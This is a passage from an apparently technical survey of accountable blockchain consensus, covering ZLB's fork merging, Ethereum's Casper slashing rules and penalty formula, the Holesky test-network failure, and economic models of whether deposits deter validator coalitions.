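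A strong commit is safe however long messages are delayed, but it may never happen if the attackers refuse to vote. Gong and colleagues therefore guarantee progress only against attackers that try to split the ledger, not stall it. They argue that attackers who want money usually benefit from keeping the system running. That may be true, but a competitor or a hostile government might be satisfied with stopping the ledger.

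### Deceitful and benign faults

Both of these designs eventually keep only one of two conflicting payments. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) describes a "Zero-Loss Blockchain" that keeps both and charges the difference to the culprits. It is built on Basilic, a family of agreement protocols that treats attempts to split a ledger differently from failures that only slow it down.

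The model has three kinds of faulty participant. A deceitful one sends conflicting messages to cause a disagreement but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign one may crash or send useless messages, but never sends conflicting messages that could split the group. A Byzantine one can do anything, including sending conflicting messages and then going silent. Let d, q and t be their numbers, so that in this model t counts only the fully Byzantine participants. Agreement is possible if and only if

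n > 3t + d + 2q.

The formula follows from two requirements on h, the number of votes needed for a decision. To prevent a split, h must be greater than (n + d + t)/2, because deceitful and Byzantine participants can vote on both sides. To avoid a stall, h must be at most n − q − t, because benign and Byzantine participants may not vote at all. A suitable h exists only if (n + d + t)/2 < n − q − t, which rearranges to the formula.

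Deceitful participants do not appear in the second requirement because Basilic removes them during the vote. If a decision takes too long, the participants exchange the signed messages they have received. They drop anyone who has signed conflicting messages, lower the number of votes required and recount. In a group of 90 with h = 60, Basilic can reach agreement despite 59 faulty participants, 29 of them deceitful and 30 benign. If every faulty participant is fully Byzantine, it tolerates only the usual 29.

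### Replacing the culprits

When more participants are deceitful than Basilic can tolerate, ZLB lets the ledger fork and repairs it afterwards. Once an honest participant has proof against a third of the group, it stops the current vote and ignores those culprits. The remaining participants then use Basilic to agree on whom to exclude. In a second vote, they choose replacements from a pool of candidates. The software takes candidates evenly from all accepted proposals, so no single participant can pick all the new members.

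The replacements may also be dishonest, in which case the ledger could fork again and the group would exclude them too. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that the forks eventually stop, but they assume that the pool is finite, contains enough honest candidates, and that excluded participants don't re-enter it during the same attack. An attacker that could keep adding new identities to the pool would violate the assumption that it is finite.

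The number of votes required for exclusion involves a trade-off:

| Share of remaining participants needed to exclude | ZLB recovers if attackers are below | Participants know when forks are over if attackers are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 of the group | never |
| 2/3 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last column matters because some honest participants may not yet know about the exclusion and can keep accepting blocks that carry the culprits' votes. Participants may therefore discover another conflicting branch after the repair seems complete.

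In all three cases, at most a third of the group can be benign or Byzantine, so the "colluding majorities" in the title must consist mostly of attackers that keep taking part in the protocol. Gong and colleagues make a similar assumption.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli tested ZLB on 90 rented machines in five regions of North America and Europe. With no faults, it processed 16,626 transactions a second, 5.6 times as many as HotStuff. Most of this advantage comes from combining batches of transactions from many participants in each decision, not from recovery. HotStuff decides on one batch at a time. Red Belly, a similar blockchain without accountability, was faster than ZLB.

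The researchers also simulated attacks by just under five ninths of the group. With long network delays, excluding the culprits took up to 57 seconds, mainly because the participants had to check many signatures, and adding replacements took up to 21 seconds. Merging two blocks of 10,000 conflicting transactions took 41 milliseconds. With realistic delays, attackers who voted both ways could barely cause a single disagreement in large groups. When the researchers delayed messages between honest participants by ten seconds, the same attack on 100 machines produced up to 52 conflicting proposals.

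### How large the deposits must be

ZLB pays for conflicting transactions from deposits that participants make when they join. To size the deposits, the group first limits the total value of the payments in one block. If the limit is $1 million and attackers can split the ledger into m branches, they can spend the same money m times and gain up to (m − 1) million dollars.

The software holds each deposit for w further blocks, and users wait equally long before treating a payment as irreversible. To profit, the attackers must keep the fork going for w + 1 blocks in a row. If they succeed in each block with probability p, they succeed overall with probability pʷ⁺¹. Otherwise they lose their deposits, which together equal a fraction b of the limit. On average, the confiscated deposits cover the losses if

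b(1 − pʷ⁺¹) ≥ (m − 1)pʷ⁺¹.

For example, if half of the participants are deceitful, they can create three branches. With total deposits of a tenth of the limit and p = 0.55, the condition requires w = 5. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli give w = 4, which is slightly too low. With p = 0.9, w must be 28. Since any coalition that can fork the ledger includes at least a third of the participants, each of 90 participants would have to deposit about $3,300.

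"Zero loss" therefore means zero loss on average. In this example, a successful attack could take $2 million, while the smallest coalition able to fork the ledger would have deposited only $100,000. The system relies on deposits from many failed attacks to pay for each successful one, and those deposits are not there if the first attack succeeds.

The condition also fails if p = 1, because no deposit is then large enough. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli acknowledge that this can happen under partial synchrony if the membership stays fixed, since the attackers can keep the honest groups apart until the deposits have been returned. They therefore assume that messages between the separated groups are not too much slower than messages within them. They also suggest choosing a new random committee for each block, which would make it harder for the same attackers to sustain a fork.

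### One coin on two branches

Suppose a customer, Alice, has a single coin worth $90,000. She uses it to pay Bob on the branch that A and B accept, and to pay Carol on the branch that F and G accept. C, D and E, who made the fork possible, have each deposited $40,000.

When A receives the other branch, ZLB's software goes through its transactions one by one. It skips any that A already has and adds those that spend money still available. When it reaches the payment to Carol, it finds that Alice's coin has already gone to Bob. It keeps the payment anyway and takes $90,000 from the culprits' deposits to fund it. F does the same in reverse, using the deposits to fund the payment to Bob. The balances are the same in both cases:

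| | Before | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $90,000 | $0 |
| Bob | $0 | $90,000 |
| Carol | $0 | $90,000 |
| Deposits of C, D and E | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $210,000 |

C, D and E cover the second payment, and Alice keeps whatever she bought from Bob and Carol. If Alice was working with C, D and E, the group has paid for both purchases. If the deposits had been only $60,000, the merge would have left a $30,000 shortfall.

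Blocks from the other branch may arrive out of order. If Carol has already paid someone else, A might see that payment before it sees Alice's payment to Carol. The software then temporarily covers Carol's payment from the deposits. Once Carol's own money appears in the ledger, the software uses it to refill the deposits.

The other two designs would leave Bob or Carol with nothing. Under the rule of Gong and colleagues, all the firms move to one branch. If that is A and B's branch, Bob keeps the $90,000 and Carol's payment disappears. Under Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's rule, if the firms discover the fork within 2Δ*, neither payment survives at first. Removing C, D and E leaves four firms, two with the payment to Bob and two with the payment to Carol, so neither payment has a majority. The firms return to the last entry they share and resubmit both payments, but only one can spend the coin.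 In both designs, any later payment that depended on the losing one also fails. Neither design includes compensation, although a group could add it.

### What a merge cannot undo

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli chose to keep both payments partly because transactions can have effects outside the ledger. If Carol has shipped a machine to Alice, reversing the payment does not bring the machine back. With ZLB, she at least has the money. This works because money is interchangeable, and Carol does not care whether the $90,000 comes from Alice or from C.

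If Alice had sold the same house to both Bob and Carol, only one of them could keep it. ZLB would take the house back from the other buyer in exchange for a payment agreed in advance. But that payment may not reflect what the house was worth to that buyer, who may already have sold another home to pay for it.

Money is an even poorer remedy for the disclosure of a secret. Suppose a hospital releases a patient's file whenever the ledger records the patient's consent, and one branch contains the consent while the other contains its withdrawal. The merged ledger can show that the consent was no longer valid, but the recipient has already read the file. The firms can exclude everyone who helped cause the fork and compensate the patient, but they can't undo the disclosure.

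For such actions, the only protection is to wait before acting. The hospital could hold the file until the consent has been final for 2Δ*, or until enough participants have endorsed it for a strong commit. Waiting 2Δ* can still fail if an outage lasts longer than Δ*, and waiting for a strong commit may keep the file locked for as long as a few participants refuse to vote.

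## How slashing turns proof into a penalty

ZLB uses the culprits' deposits to pay the second of two conflicting payments. Most proof-of-stake blockchains use a simpler penalty called slashing, which destroys some or all of the culprit's deposit instead of giving it to a victim. A validator can be slashed for signing two conflicting votes, even if the ledger never forks. Ethereum has the best-documented version, and its central rules come from a 2017 design called Casper FFG.

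### Casper's two voting rules

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a layer that sits on top of an existing blockchain. The underlying chain produces blocks, and Casper's validators vote on which become final. Each vote is weighted by the validator's deposit, so "two thirds of the validators" means validators holding two thirds of the deposited money.

Validators vote only on occasional blocks called checkpoints. In the original design every hundredth block was a checkpoint. Ethereum now has one per epoch, a period of 32 twelve-second slots. A checkpoint's height is its position in the sequence of checkpoints.

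Each vote names a source checkpoint and a later target checkpoint on the same branch. The source must be justified, meaning that it already has enough support. If two thirds of the validators vote for the same source and target, their votes form a link, and the target becomes justified too. The chain's first block counts as justified from the start. A justified checkpoint becomes final once a link runs from it to the next checkpoint.

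A validator loses its deposit if it breaks either of two rules:

1. It must not cast two different votes with the same target height.
2. It must not cast a vote that surrounds another of its votes. A vote from height 3 to height 8 surrounds a vote from 5 to 6, because it starts earlier and ends later.

The surround rule plays the same role as a lock in PBFT or HotStuff. A validator that voted from 5 to 6 helped to finalise checkpoint 5, and it would be disregarding that checkpoint if it later voted from 3 to 8 on another branch. Because every vote includes the height of its source, the two signed votes prove the violation without anyone's message logs. The extra field in HotStuff-view has the same purpose. Buterin and Griffith had earlier used four rules, but dropped two so that nobody would need to know the chain's state to judge a violation.

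### Why a fork convicts a third of the stake

Suppose two conflicting checkpoints, X and Y, are both final, and X has height 5. Two thirds of the validators must have voted for the link from X to its successor at height 6.

If Y also has height 5, another two thirds voted for a link from Y to a different checkpoint at height 6. The two groups share at least

2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

of the deposits, and everyone in the overlap has broken the first rule.

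If Y is higher than X, a series of links leads from the first block to Y along Y's branch. If one of these links ended at height 5 or 6, its target would conflict with X or X's successor, and a third of the validators would have voted for two targets at the same height. Otherwise, one of the links starts below height 5 and ends above height 6, so it surrounds the link from 5 to 6. At least a third of the validators voted for both links and so broke the second rule.

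The argument holds regardless of message delays or how many validators are dishonest. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) reports that researchers have also checked it by computer, using the proof assistant Coq.

The guarantee that a fork exposes violators assumes that both sides count votes from the same validators. If membership changes differently on the two branches, their quorums may have almost no validators in common, and the fork might not prove anyone guilty. Buterin and Griffith therefore require each link to have two thirds of the votes in both the current membership and the previous one. Ethereum instead limits how much stake can join or leave in each epoch.

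### From two signatures to a confiscated deposit

On Ethereum, the process has five steps:

1. A computer on the network notices that a validator has signed two conflicting votes, or two different blocks for the same slot. Anyone can run software that looks for this.
2. It sends the two signed messages to the validators, and the one whose turn it is to propose a block includes them.
3. The other validators check that both signatures are valid, that the messages conflict and that the accused validator has not already been slashed or become free to withdraw.
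4. If the evidence passes, the software immediately deducts an initial penalty and puts the offender in the queue to leave.
5. About 18 days later it deducts a further penalty, which depends on how many others committed offences around the same time. The offender can withdraw whatever remains after about 36 days.

The offender does not leave at once, but it can no longer do useful work. *Part 2* of Benjamin Edgington's online handbook, eth2book, explains that the network treats the offender's blocks as invalid and penalises it as if it were absent, whatever it does.

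A block's proposer earns a reward for including the evidence. The code allows seven eighths of that reward to go to whoever found the evidence, but in practice the proposer gets everything, because it could copy someone else's report and submit it as its own. eth2book observes that volunteers have so far been enough to find offences, and only one needs to be looking. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that the network identified 81% of violations within ten slots, or two minutes.

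The penalty depends on the ledger it is meant to protect. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) emphasises that it takes effect only when a finalised block contains the evidence. A coalition large enough to decide which blocks become final could leave the evidence out until its members had withdrawn their deposits. Buterin and Griffith expected honest validators to treat a branch that kept omitting evidence as under attack and move to another branch, which requires people to notice and act.

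If the chain forks, a validator may lose its deposit on one branch and keep it on the other. Ethereum's software does not choose between the branches. Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* that a validator that has seen one block finalised will not consider a conflicting block, even if that block also has enough votes to be finalised. People would have to agree on a branch before anyone knew which confiscations counted.

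### Why withdrawals are delayed

If validators could withdraw immediately, one could sign two conflicting votes and take out its deposit before anyone compared them. Casper therefore holds a departing validator's deposit for a withdrawal delay, originally about four months, during which the validator can still lose it.

Buterin and Griffith give an informal argument for how long the delay must be. Let δ be the longest time a message takes to get from one user's software to everyone else's. Within 2δ of the earlier of two conflicting checkpoints, everyone has seen the offending votes. Users allow another 2δ for the evidence to enter the ledger, and afterwards reject any branch that lacks it. A delay longer than 4δ is enough to catch the offenders on every branch that users accept. If messages could take a week, the deposits would have to stay locked for more than four weeks.

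Ethereum's minimum wait is much shorter. According to *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023), a validator with a clean record waits at least 256 epochs, about 27 hours, after leaving. It must first get through the exit queue, which is quick when empty but releases at most 256 ether per epoch under Ethereum's *Electra* specification. If 36 million ether were staked and validators holding a third of it, enough to fork the ledger, tried to leave together, the last of them would wait about 208 days.

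The delay also exposes validators to extortion. A thief with a validator's voting key may be unable to withdraw the deposit, but can get it destroyed by signing conflicting votes. The owner cannot escape this threat by leaving, because the thief can carry it out while the owner waits in the queue.

Ethereum no longer accepts evidence against a validator once its withdrawal date has passed, so the validator can then sign a false history with its old keys without losing any stake. Casper guards against this by having users never reverse a block they have seen finalised, and connect at least once every month or two. New users, and those who have been away for longer, need a recent checkpoint from a source they trust.

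### Ethereum's penalty formula

Let B be the validator's deposit as counted for voting, T the total active stake, and S the stake that Ethereum has slashed within a 36-day window, normally from 18 days before the validator's own slashing to 18 days after it. Leaving aside rounding, the two penalties are:

initial penalty = B / 4096

proportional penalty = B × min(1, 3S/T)

The validator also loses money for missing votes while it waits to leave. In *Beyond the Basics*, the staking company Figment puts this loss at about 0.05 ether.

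These values were in force on Ethereum's main network in late 2026. The multiplier of 3 dates from an older upgrade called Bellatrix. The divisor of 4096 came with the Electra upgrade of May 2025, which also raised the maximum deposit with voting weight from 32 to 2,048 ether. The old initial penalty of 1/32, which eth2book still gives, would have cost the largest validators 64 ether for a single mistake, compared with half an ether now. According to Ethereum, its next upgrade went live in December 2025. A later Ethereum document, *test process proposer slashing*, still lists the divisor of 4096 as inherited from Electra. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that the upgrade after that, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network as of 27 November 2026.

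A validator with 32 ether faces an initial penalty of 32/4096, or about 0.008 ether. If Ethereum slashes 1% of all stake in the same period, the proportional penalty is 32 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.96 ether. If it slashes a third, the proportional penalty is 32 × 3 × 1/3 = 32 ether, the whole deposit.

Blockchains built on Tendermint typically take a fixed share of the deposit instead. The Cosmos Hub, the best known of them, has long set the penalty for signing two conflicting blocks at 5%, and it also bans the validator permanently. The table compares the two approaches for a deposit of 32 ether or the equivalent, and includes the losses for missed votes on Ethereum.

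| Stake slashed in the same period | Loss on Ethereum | Share of deposit | Fixed 5% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validator alone | 0.06 ether | 0.2% | 1.6 ether |
| 1% | 1.02 ether | 3.2% | 1.6 ether |
| 5% | 4.86 ether | 15% | 1.6 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether | 100% | 1.6 ether |

The fixed penalty is harsher than Ethereum's only when the validators who offend together hold less than about 1.6% of the stake. A coalition with exactly a third of the stake would lose all of it under Ethereum's formula, but only a twentieth of it under the fixed penalty.

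Ethereum's penalties rise in this way because signatures do not show intent. One validator that votes twice cannot fork the ledger and has most likely made a mistake, whereas a fork requires a third of the stake to offend at about the same time. The formula therefore uses the number of simultaneous offences to gauge the danger, and the multiplier of 3 makes the penalty reach 100% when a fork becomes possible. The rising penalty also gives operators a reason not to depend on the same software or hosting company as everybody else.

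A severe penalty has a drawback even if nobody attacks. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) points out that tougher slashing makes a given group of validators more secure but can discourage honest people from joining, because they might be slashed too.

The timetable in the Electra code could also weaken the penalty for a very large attack. Slashed validators join the ordinary exit queue, and the proportional penalty is charged 18 days before a validator's withdrawal date, based on a record of slashings that covers only the previous 36 days. Suppose Ethereum slashed 12 million out of 36 million ether in one day, starting with an empty queue. Only validators that could leave the queue within about 53 days, holding about 3 million ether, would reach the penalty date while the slashings were still on record. The rest would avoid the proportional penalty under the code as written, though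 they would still lose money for missed votes, and lose it faster if the ledger stopped finalising blocks. eth2book's statement that conflicting finality burns at least a third of all staked ether therefore seems too strong, unless people intervened or the code changed.

### Who has been slashed

Ethereum had slashed 248 validators by 15 May 2023, 230 for signing conflicting votes and 18 for proposing two blocks for one slot. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* counted 414 by February 2024, about 0.035% of all validators that had ever made a deposit. The total had reached 525 by September 2025, according to data from the research firm MigaLabs in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*.

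Almost all known cases of slashing were accidents. The usual cause is an operator running the same key on two machines, often a main one and a backup, which see slightly different versions of the chain. The staking company Everstake describes the first two cases below, and CryptoSlate describes the others.

| Operator | Validators | Cause | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staked | 75 | A bug introduced while trying to improve efficiency | 18 ether |
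| RockLogic | 11 | The same keys active in two clusters | 11.19 ether |
| Bitcoin Suisse (2023) | nearly 100 | Incorrect votes | almost $200,000 |
| Mostly Ankr (2025) | 40 | Conflicting votes, possibly after a botched migration | about $52,000 (estimate) |

The last figure is doubtful. CryptoSlate reached it by assuming that every validator lost 0.3 ether, as one reportedly did, but the initial penalty for a 32-ether deposit was only 0.008 ether. CryptoSlate also claimed in its headline that the penalty wiped out the validators' funds, which is wrong whichever figure is used.

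eth2book mentions one deliberate offence, by a proposer that attacked a relay. Relays pass ready-made blocks from specialist builders to proposers, and keep the contents hidden until the proposer has signed. In April 2023 a proposer signed a block to see its contents, then signed a different block for the same slot that exploited the trading bots whose transactions it had seen. US prosecutors later put the proceeds at about $25 million. The initial penalty was at most one ether, then worth less than $2,000. The proposer broke a slashing rule on purpose, but was stealing from traders and made no attempt to finalise two conflicting ledgers. There is no known case on Ethereum's main network of validators deliberately trying to do that.

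### The Holesky failure

The closest Ethereum has come to a mass offence was on Holesky, a test network where ether has no value. On 24 February 2025, developers activated the upgrade containing Electra there. Three widely used programs for processing transactions, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky's deposit contract in their settings, so they accepted a block that correctly configured programs rejected. Most validators relied on these three programs, so a majority voted for the invalid branch, and their votes justified a checkpoint on it.

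These validators had not yet broken either of Casper's rules, but they could not easily return to the valid branch without breaking one. Suppose a validator had voted from a justified checkpoint at height 10 to a checkpoint at height 11 on the invalid branch, while the latest justified checkpoint on the valid branch was at height 8. A new vote from 8 to 12 would surround the old one, so Ethereum could slash the validator for correcting its mistake. Most operators run software that blocks such votes, and here it kept their validators off the valid branch. They could return safely only after that branch had justified a checkpoint at height 10 or above, which required more votes.

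To recover, the developers asked operators to repair their software, switch off the slashing protection at an agreed time on 28 February and vote on the valid branch, accepting that some would be slashed. Finality didn't return straight away, but the inactivity leak was reducing the weight of validators that were not voting on the valid branch, and on 10 March the network finalised blocks again after two weeks. So many validators were then leaving that the exit queue would have taken more than a year to clear, and the developers opened a new test network, Hoodi, for operators who needed to test withdrawals.

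On the main network, the same bug would have forced operators to choose between gradually losing money while absent and risking a slashing penalty by returning. If more than a third of the stake had tried to return at once, the formula would have penalised a configuration error as if it were the most serious kind of attack. Concentrated ownership creates the same danger. Neu and colleagues note that one organisation, Lido, controlled more than a third of Ethereum's validators in June 2023, raising concern that a technical fault or a successful deception could affect all of them at once.

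### What the record shows about deterrence

Ethereum's main network has never finalised two conflicting checkpoints. The threat of slashing may be one reason, but there are others. Chung and Liu-Zhang put the total stake at roughly $100 billion, so an attacker would have to buy about $33 billion of it or win over the people who hold it. Large operators would also risk losing customers and facing legal action.

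Comparing Ethereum with Solana, the obvious example of a blockchain without automatic penalties, does little to show what slashing adds. Solana has relied on social slashing, in which people agree outside the protocol to restart the network and confiscate an offender's stake. The infrastructure company Helius reports that Solana has never slashed a validator. If large attacks are rare with or without automatic slashing, we can learn little about its effect from their absence on Ethereum.

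The accidents show that the network can detect a double signature within minutes and punish the right key, but they can't show whether the penalty would deter someone who expected to profit, because none of these operators meant to break the rules. A small penalty did fail to stop the relay attacker, who expected to make millions, but Ethereum deliberately keeps the penalty for a single offender small.

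The large penalties remain untested. According to eth2book, no slashing before the Electra upgrade was part of a group big enough to incur a proportional penalty. The evidence from Ethereum therefore covers only small penalties, while the argument that slashing would deter a coalition with a third of the stake depends on large ones, and on whether that coalition could block them.

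## Whether deposits deter rational coalitions

No group of validators has ever incurred Ethereum's large penalties, so the claim that these penalties deter coalitions rests on theory. The theory assumes that validators are rational, meaning they break the rules whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Its conclusions depend mostly on who carries out the punishment and how much the attackers could gain.

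### The basic condition

Suppose an offender could gain b from misconduct and has a bond of s, which it loses with probability p. If punishment also cancels the gain, the offender receives b with probability 1 − p and loses s with probability p. On average, misconduct does not pay when

p·s > (1 − p)·b.

This describes a fraudulent transfer that the group can simply reverse. But if Carol has already shipped a machine in exchange for a payment that later disappears, the offender keeps the machine even if it is caught. Misconduct then does not pay when

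p·s > b.

The table shows how large the bond must be when the offender could gain $90,000.

| Chance of punishment | Bond must exceed, if punishment cancels the gain | Bond must exceed, if the offender keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $810,000 | $900,000 |
| 50% | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $909 | $90,909 |

Whatever the chance of punishment, deterring an offender that keeps its gain b when punished takes a bond exactly b larger than deterring one that loses the gain. So when punishment is almost certain, a small bond deters an offender that would lose the gain, but deterring one that would keep it takes a bond of at least b. ZLB's deposit formula assumes the gain is cancelled, because a fork that ends too soon earns the attackers nothing.

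For a coalition, b is the total gain and s is the sum of its members' bonds. The chance of punishment is harder to determine, because a large enough coalition may be able to prevent punishment.

### How much a fork can earn

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) applies the condition for kept gains to a whole coalition and assumes that punishment is certain. It considers a ledger safe if the attackers' minimum loss exceeds their maximum gain. A fork requires a third of the stake, so the attackers lose at least that much. In June 2023, validators had staked about $33 billion on Ethereum, so an attack would have cost about $11 billion. The ledger held assets worth about $410 billion.

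But attackers could not take all of those assets, because honest validators check every transaction and would reject a block that moved money without its owner's consent. A fork lets attackers spend the same money twice, but this is profitable only if they receive something outside the ledger in return, such as dollars from an exchange or coins on another blockchain. If both halves of a trade are on the same ledger, a fork reverses both.

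Attackers also have limited time. If a conflicting branch appears long after the first one, users know which is older and ignore the newer one. The attackers must therefore reveal the second branch while people still can't agree on which came first, a window that Deb and colleagues call the reversion period. The attackers can gain at most the value of everything that others hand over outside the ledger during one such period. An exchange that waits until the period has passed before paying out dollars is not at risk.

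Nobody knows how large this total is, because exchanges don't have to disclose how much they pay out without waiting. A ledger's designers can therefore calculate s fairly easily but can only estimate b.

### Making an attack expensive only for the attackers

Attackers need to hold a large stake only while the attack lasts. If the total stake is $100 billion and investors could earn 3% a year elsewhere, holding a third of it for one day costs about $2.7 million. Losing that third would cost about $33 billion. The economist Eric Budish showed earlier that attackers pay only the holding cost if nothing happens to them afterwards.

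Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, make the best case for deposits. They compare the market value of each participant's holdings before an attack and after its effects are complete. A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every possible fork makes the attackers poorer but not the honest participants.

Suppose attackers own 40 of a ledger's 100 coins, and each coin is worth $1,000.

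| What follows the fork | Attackers' coins | Honest participants' coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| The price halves | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| The protocol confiscates 34 of the attackers' coins | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Only confiscation meets the definition. Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, relied on something closer to a fall in the currency's price, arguing that a miner with most of the computing power would not want to undermine its own wealth. Bitcoin's users could also respond to an attack by changing the calculation that miners perform. This would make the attackers' specialised machines worthless, but it would ruin honest miners too. Budish and colleagues add that there is little evidence that double payments make a currency's price crash.

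Deb and colleagues show that a falling price is also a poor defence against bribery. Suppose a validator has staked $100 and earns $1 for honest work. There is no slashing, and a successful attack would make the currency worthless. An outsider offers the validator $2 if it joins an attack that fails, and one cent if it joins one that succeeds.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Validator refuses | $101 | $0 |
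| Validator accepts | $102 | $0.01 |

Accepting pays more in both cases, because a successful attack destroys the validator's stake whether or not it took part. If enough validators accept, the attack succeeds and costs the outsider one cent per bribed validator. With slashing, a validator that refuses keeps its $100 and one that accepts loses it, so the bribe has to exceed $100. Bribing enough validators then costs at least a third of the total stake.

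### When targeted punishment is possible

Whether a protocol can punish only the attackers depends on the network and on whether honest participants stay online. Budish and colleagues prove three results:

| Messages arrive within a known time | Honest participants are always online | Targeted punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Impossible if attackers may hold half of the resources |
| No | Yes | Impossible if attackers may hold a third |
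| Yes | Yes | Possible if attackers hold less than two thirds |

In the first two rows, suitable protocols can prevent forks by smaller attackers altogether, so there is nothing to punish.

The first result is the economic counterpart of the dilemma Neu and colleagues found for ledgers that keep running while participants are offline. The evidence is the same whichever half of the participants is honest, so any rule that took the attackers' money would take honest participants' money if the roles were reversed.

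The second result is stronger because under partial synchrony attackers may lose nothing. Suppose C, D and E split the seven firms' ledger during an outage and withdraw their deposits on both branches before the two sides can compare records. A and F eventually obtain proof of guilt, but no deposits remain to confiscate. A withdrawal delay therefore deters attackers only if honest participants can communicate before it ends, by telephone if necessary.

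For the third result, Budish and colleagues designed a protocol based on Tendermint. It uses the second delivery bound, Δ*, which covers emergency communication and may be days or weeks. They added a third stage of voting because, with two stages, honest participants might not receive proof of guilt until the attackers had sold their stake. After a fork, the participants use a version of the Dolev–Strong broadcast protocol to agree on a new starting ledger that includes the penalties. This protocol works with any number of faulty participants as long as messages arrive on time, so the attackers' votes are not needed to punish them.

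*From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) adds the same property to a general method for converting fixed-membership protocols to proof of stake. Participants accept a ledger only after an extra round of confirmations from two thirds of the stake, and they use the same kind of recovery procedure after a fork.

These results show that a protocol can impose a financial loss on attackers, but not that an attack would be unprofitable, because Budish and colleagues deliberately leave out what attackers gain from double payments or from bets on the currency's price. The results establish when the bond in the basic condition is at risk, but someone still has to check that it exceeds the gain.

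### When validators must finalise their own punishment

Budish and colleagues assume that a coalition already exists. The usual argument for slashing is that rational validators would never form one, because a validator has to sign two conflicting blocks to find out whether others will join an attack, and it loses its deposit if nobody does.

Chung and Liu-Zhang challenge this argument in a paper from September 2026. They prove that rational validators can learn whether enough others are willing to attack before any of them signs anything that could forfeit its deposit. By the time evidence exists, the coalition can be large enough to block its own punishment.

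Algorithmic slashing, in which the protocol itself imposes the penalty, takes effect only through a finalised block. The validators that must approve the penalty therefore include the ones it would punish.

In the model, each validator is either honest or rational and knows only its own type. Chung and Liu-Zhang define a "monopoly threshold" as the smallest share of voting weight that lets any coalition both finalise two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the ledger. They assume that transactions go through on time and that each coalition member gains ε, which can be any positive amount, from a successful fork.

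They then prove that it is an equilibrium for all rational validators to be willing to attack, meaning that none can do better by deviating alone. If the rational validators fall short of the threshold, no attack takes place and nobody loses anything. If they reach it, they fork the ledger, keep the evidence out and withdraw their full deposits, so each gains ε. A rational validator that stayed honest would gain nothing.

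In the basic condition, p is high for a lone offender and zero for a coalition above the threshold. When p is zero, no deposit is large enough to satisfy either version of the condition.

But universal honesty is also an equilibrium, so the theorem does not show that validators would attack. If everyone else is sure to behave honestly, a rational validator without enough weight to attack alone gains nothing from being willing to attack. The theorem removes the guarantee that slashing was supposed to provide, but it does not establish which equilibrium real validators would settle on.

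### How large the coalition must be

Chung and Liu-Zhang acknowledge that their attack needs more voting power than creating a fork alone does. The exact threshold depends on the protocol. Where blocks need votes from two thirds of the stake, a coalition with more than that share can finalise any block it chooses. For example, five of the seven firms could sign both certificates themselves and never approve a block containing the evidence.

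This makes the result compatible with Budish and colleagues' result, which guarantees punishment only when attackers hold less than two thirds. If four of the seven firms cheated, the other three could use the recovery procedure to agree on a new ledger without them, as long as messages arrived within Δ*. If five cheated, neither paper offers a way for the protocol itself to punish them.

The model is idealised in other ways, and Chung and Liu-Zhang say they did not aim to design a practical attack. They ignore transaction fees and any fall in the currency's value. They also keep voting weights fixed until the whole coalition leaves at once, but Ethereum's exit queue would prevent a simultaneous exit. Suppose a coalition held 30 of 36 million staked ether, and nobody else joined or left. At 256 ether per epoch, 18 million of the coalition's ether could leave in about ten months. The coalition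 would then hold 12 of the remaining 18 million, exactly two thirds. After one more departure, it could no longer finalise blocks without honest votes, and almost 12 million of its ether would still be waiting to leave.

### Penalties from outside the protocol

Chung and Liu-Zhang limit their conclusion to algorithmic slashing and suggest that social slashing may be the only effective remedy against a coalition above the threshold. In social slashing, users, exchanges and software developers agree to abandon the attackers' branches and continue on one where the attackers' deposits are gone. The attackers cannot prevent this by outvoting the other validators, because their votes cannot force an exchange to accept their coins.

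The outside penalty does not have to be certain to deter an attack. If the coalition has staked $67 billion and would keep a gain of $1 billion, a 1.5% chance of losing the whole stake makes the attack unprofitable on average. The long exit queue also gives people months to organise the penalty.

According to Deb and colleagues, social slashing is likely to work if the attackers reveal their second branch well after the first, because people can then agree on the older one. If both appear at almost the same time, there may be no obvious choice, and merchants on either side will want to keep the branch that paid them. Holesky's developers persuaded operators to coordinate a recovery outside the protocol, but nobody was trying to stop them and the coins had no value. Nobody has tried social slashing against a coalition with billions of dollars to spend on a dispute.

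A fall in the currency's value would also hurt a coalition that was still waiting to withdraw. A coalition with $67 billion at stake would lose about $1.3 billion if the price fell 2%. This could deter a single owner, but it has less effect on a small validator that expects the attack to happen anyway, since the price will fall whether or not it joins.

### Insurance from slashed stake

Deb and colleagues propose using most of a slashed deposit as insurance for users, instead of destroying all of it. The protocol divides time into periods as long as the reversion period, and users buy cover two periods ahead so that a fork cannot also reverse the purchase. If a period lasts an hour, an exchange that expects to pay out $50 million between two and three o'clock would buy its cover between noon and one.

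The protocol never sells more cover than the smallest possible coalition would forfeit, so it could pay every insured user at once, whereas ordinary insurers keep enough money only for the claims they expect. Sales would also provide an estimate of b, because users who could lose money in a fork have a reason to insure the full amount. If demand for cover rose, the price would rise too, and the extra income would attract more validators and therefore more stake.

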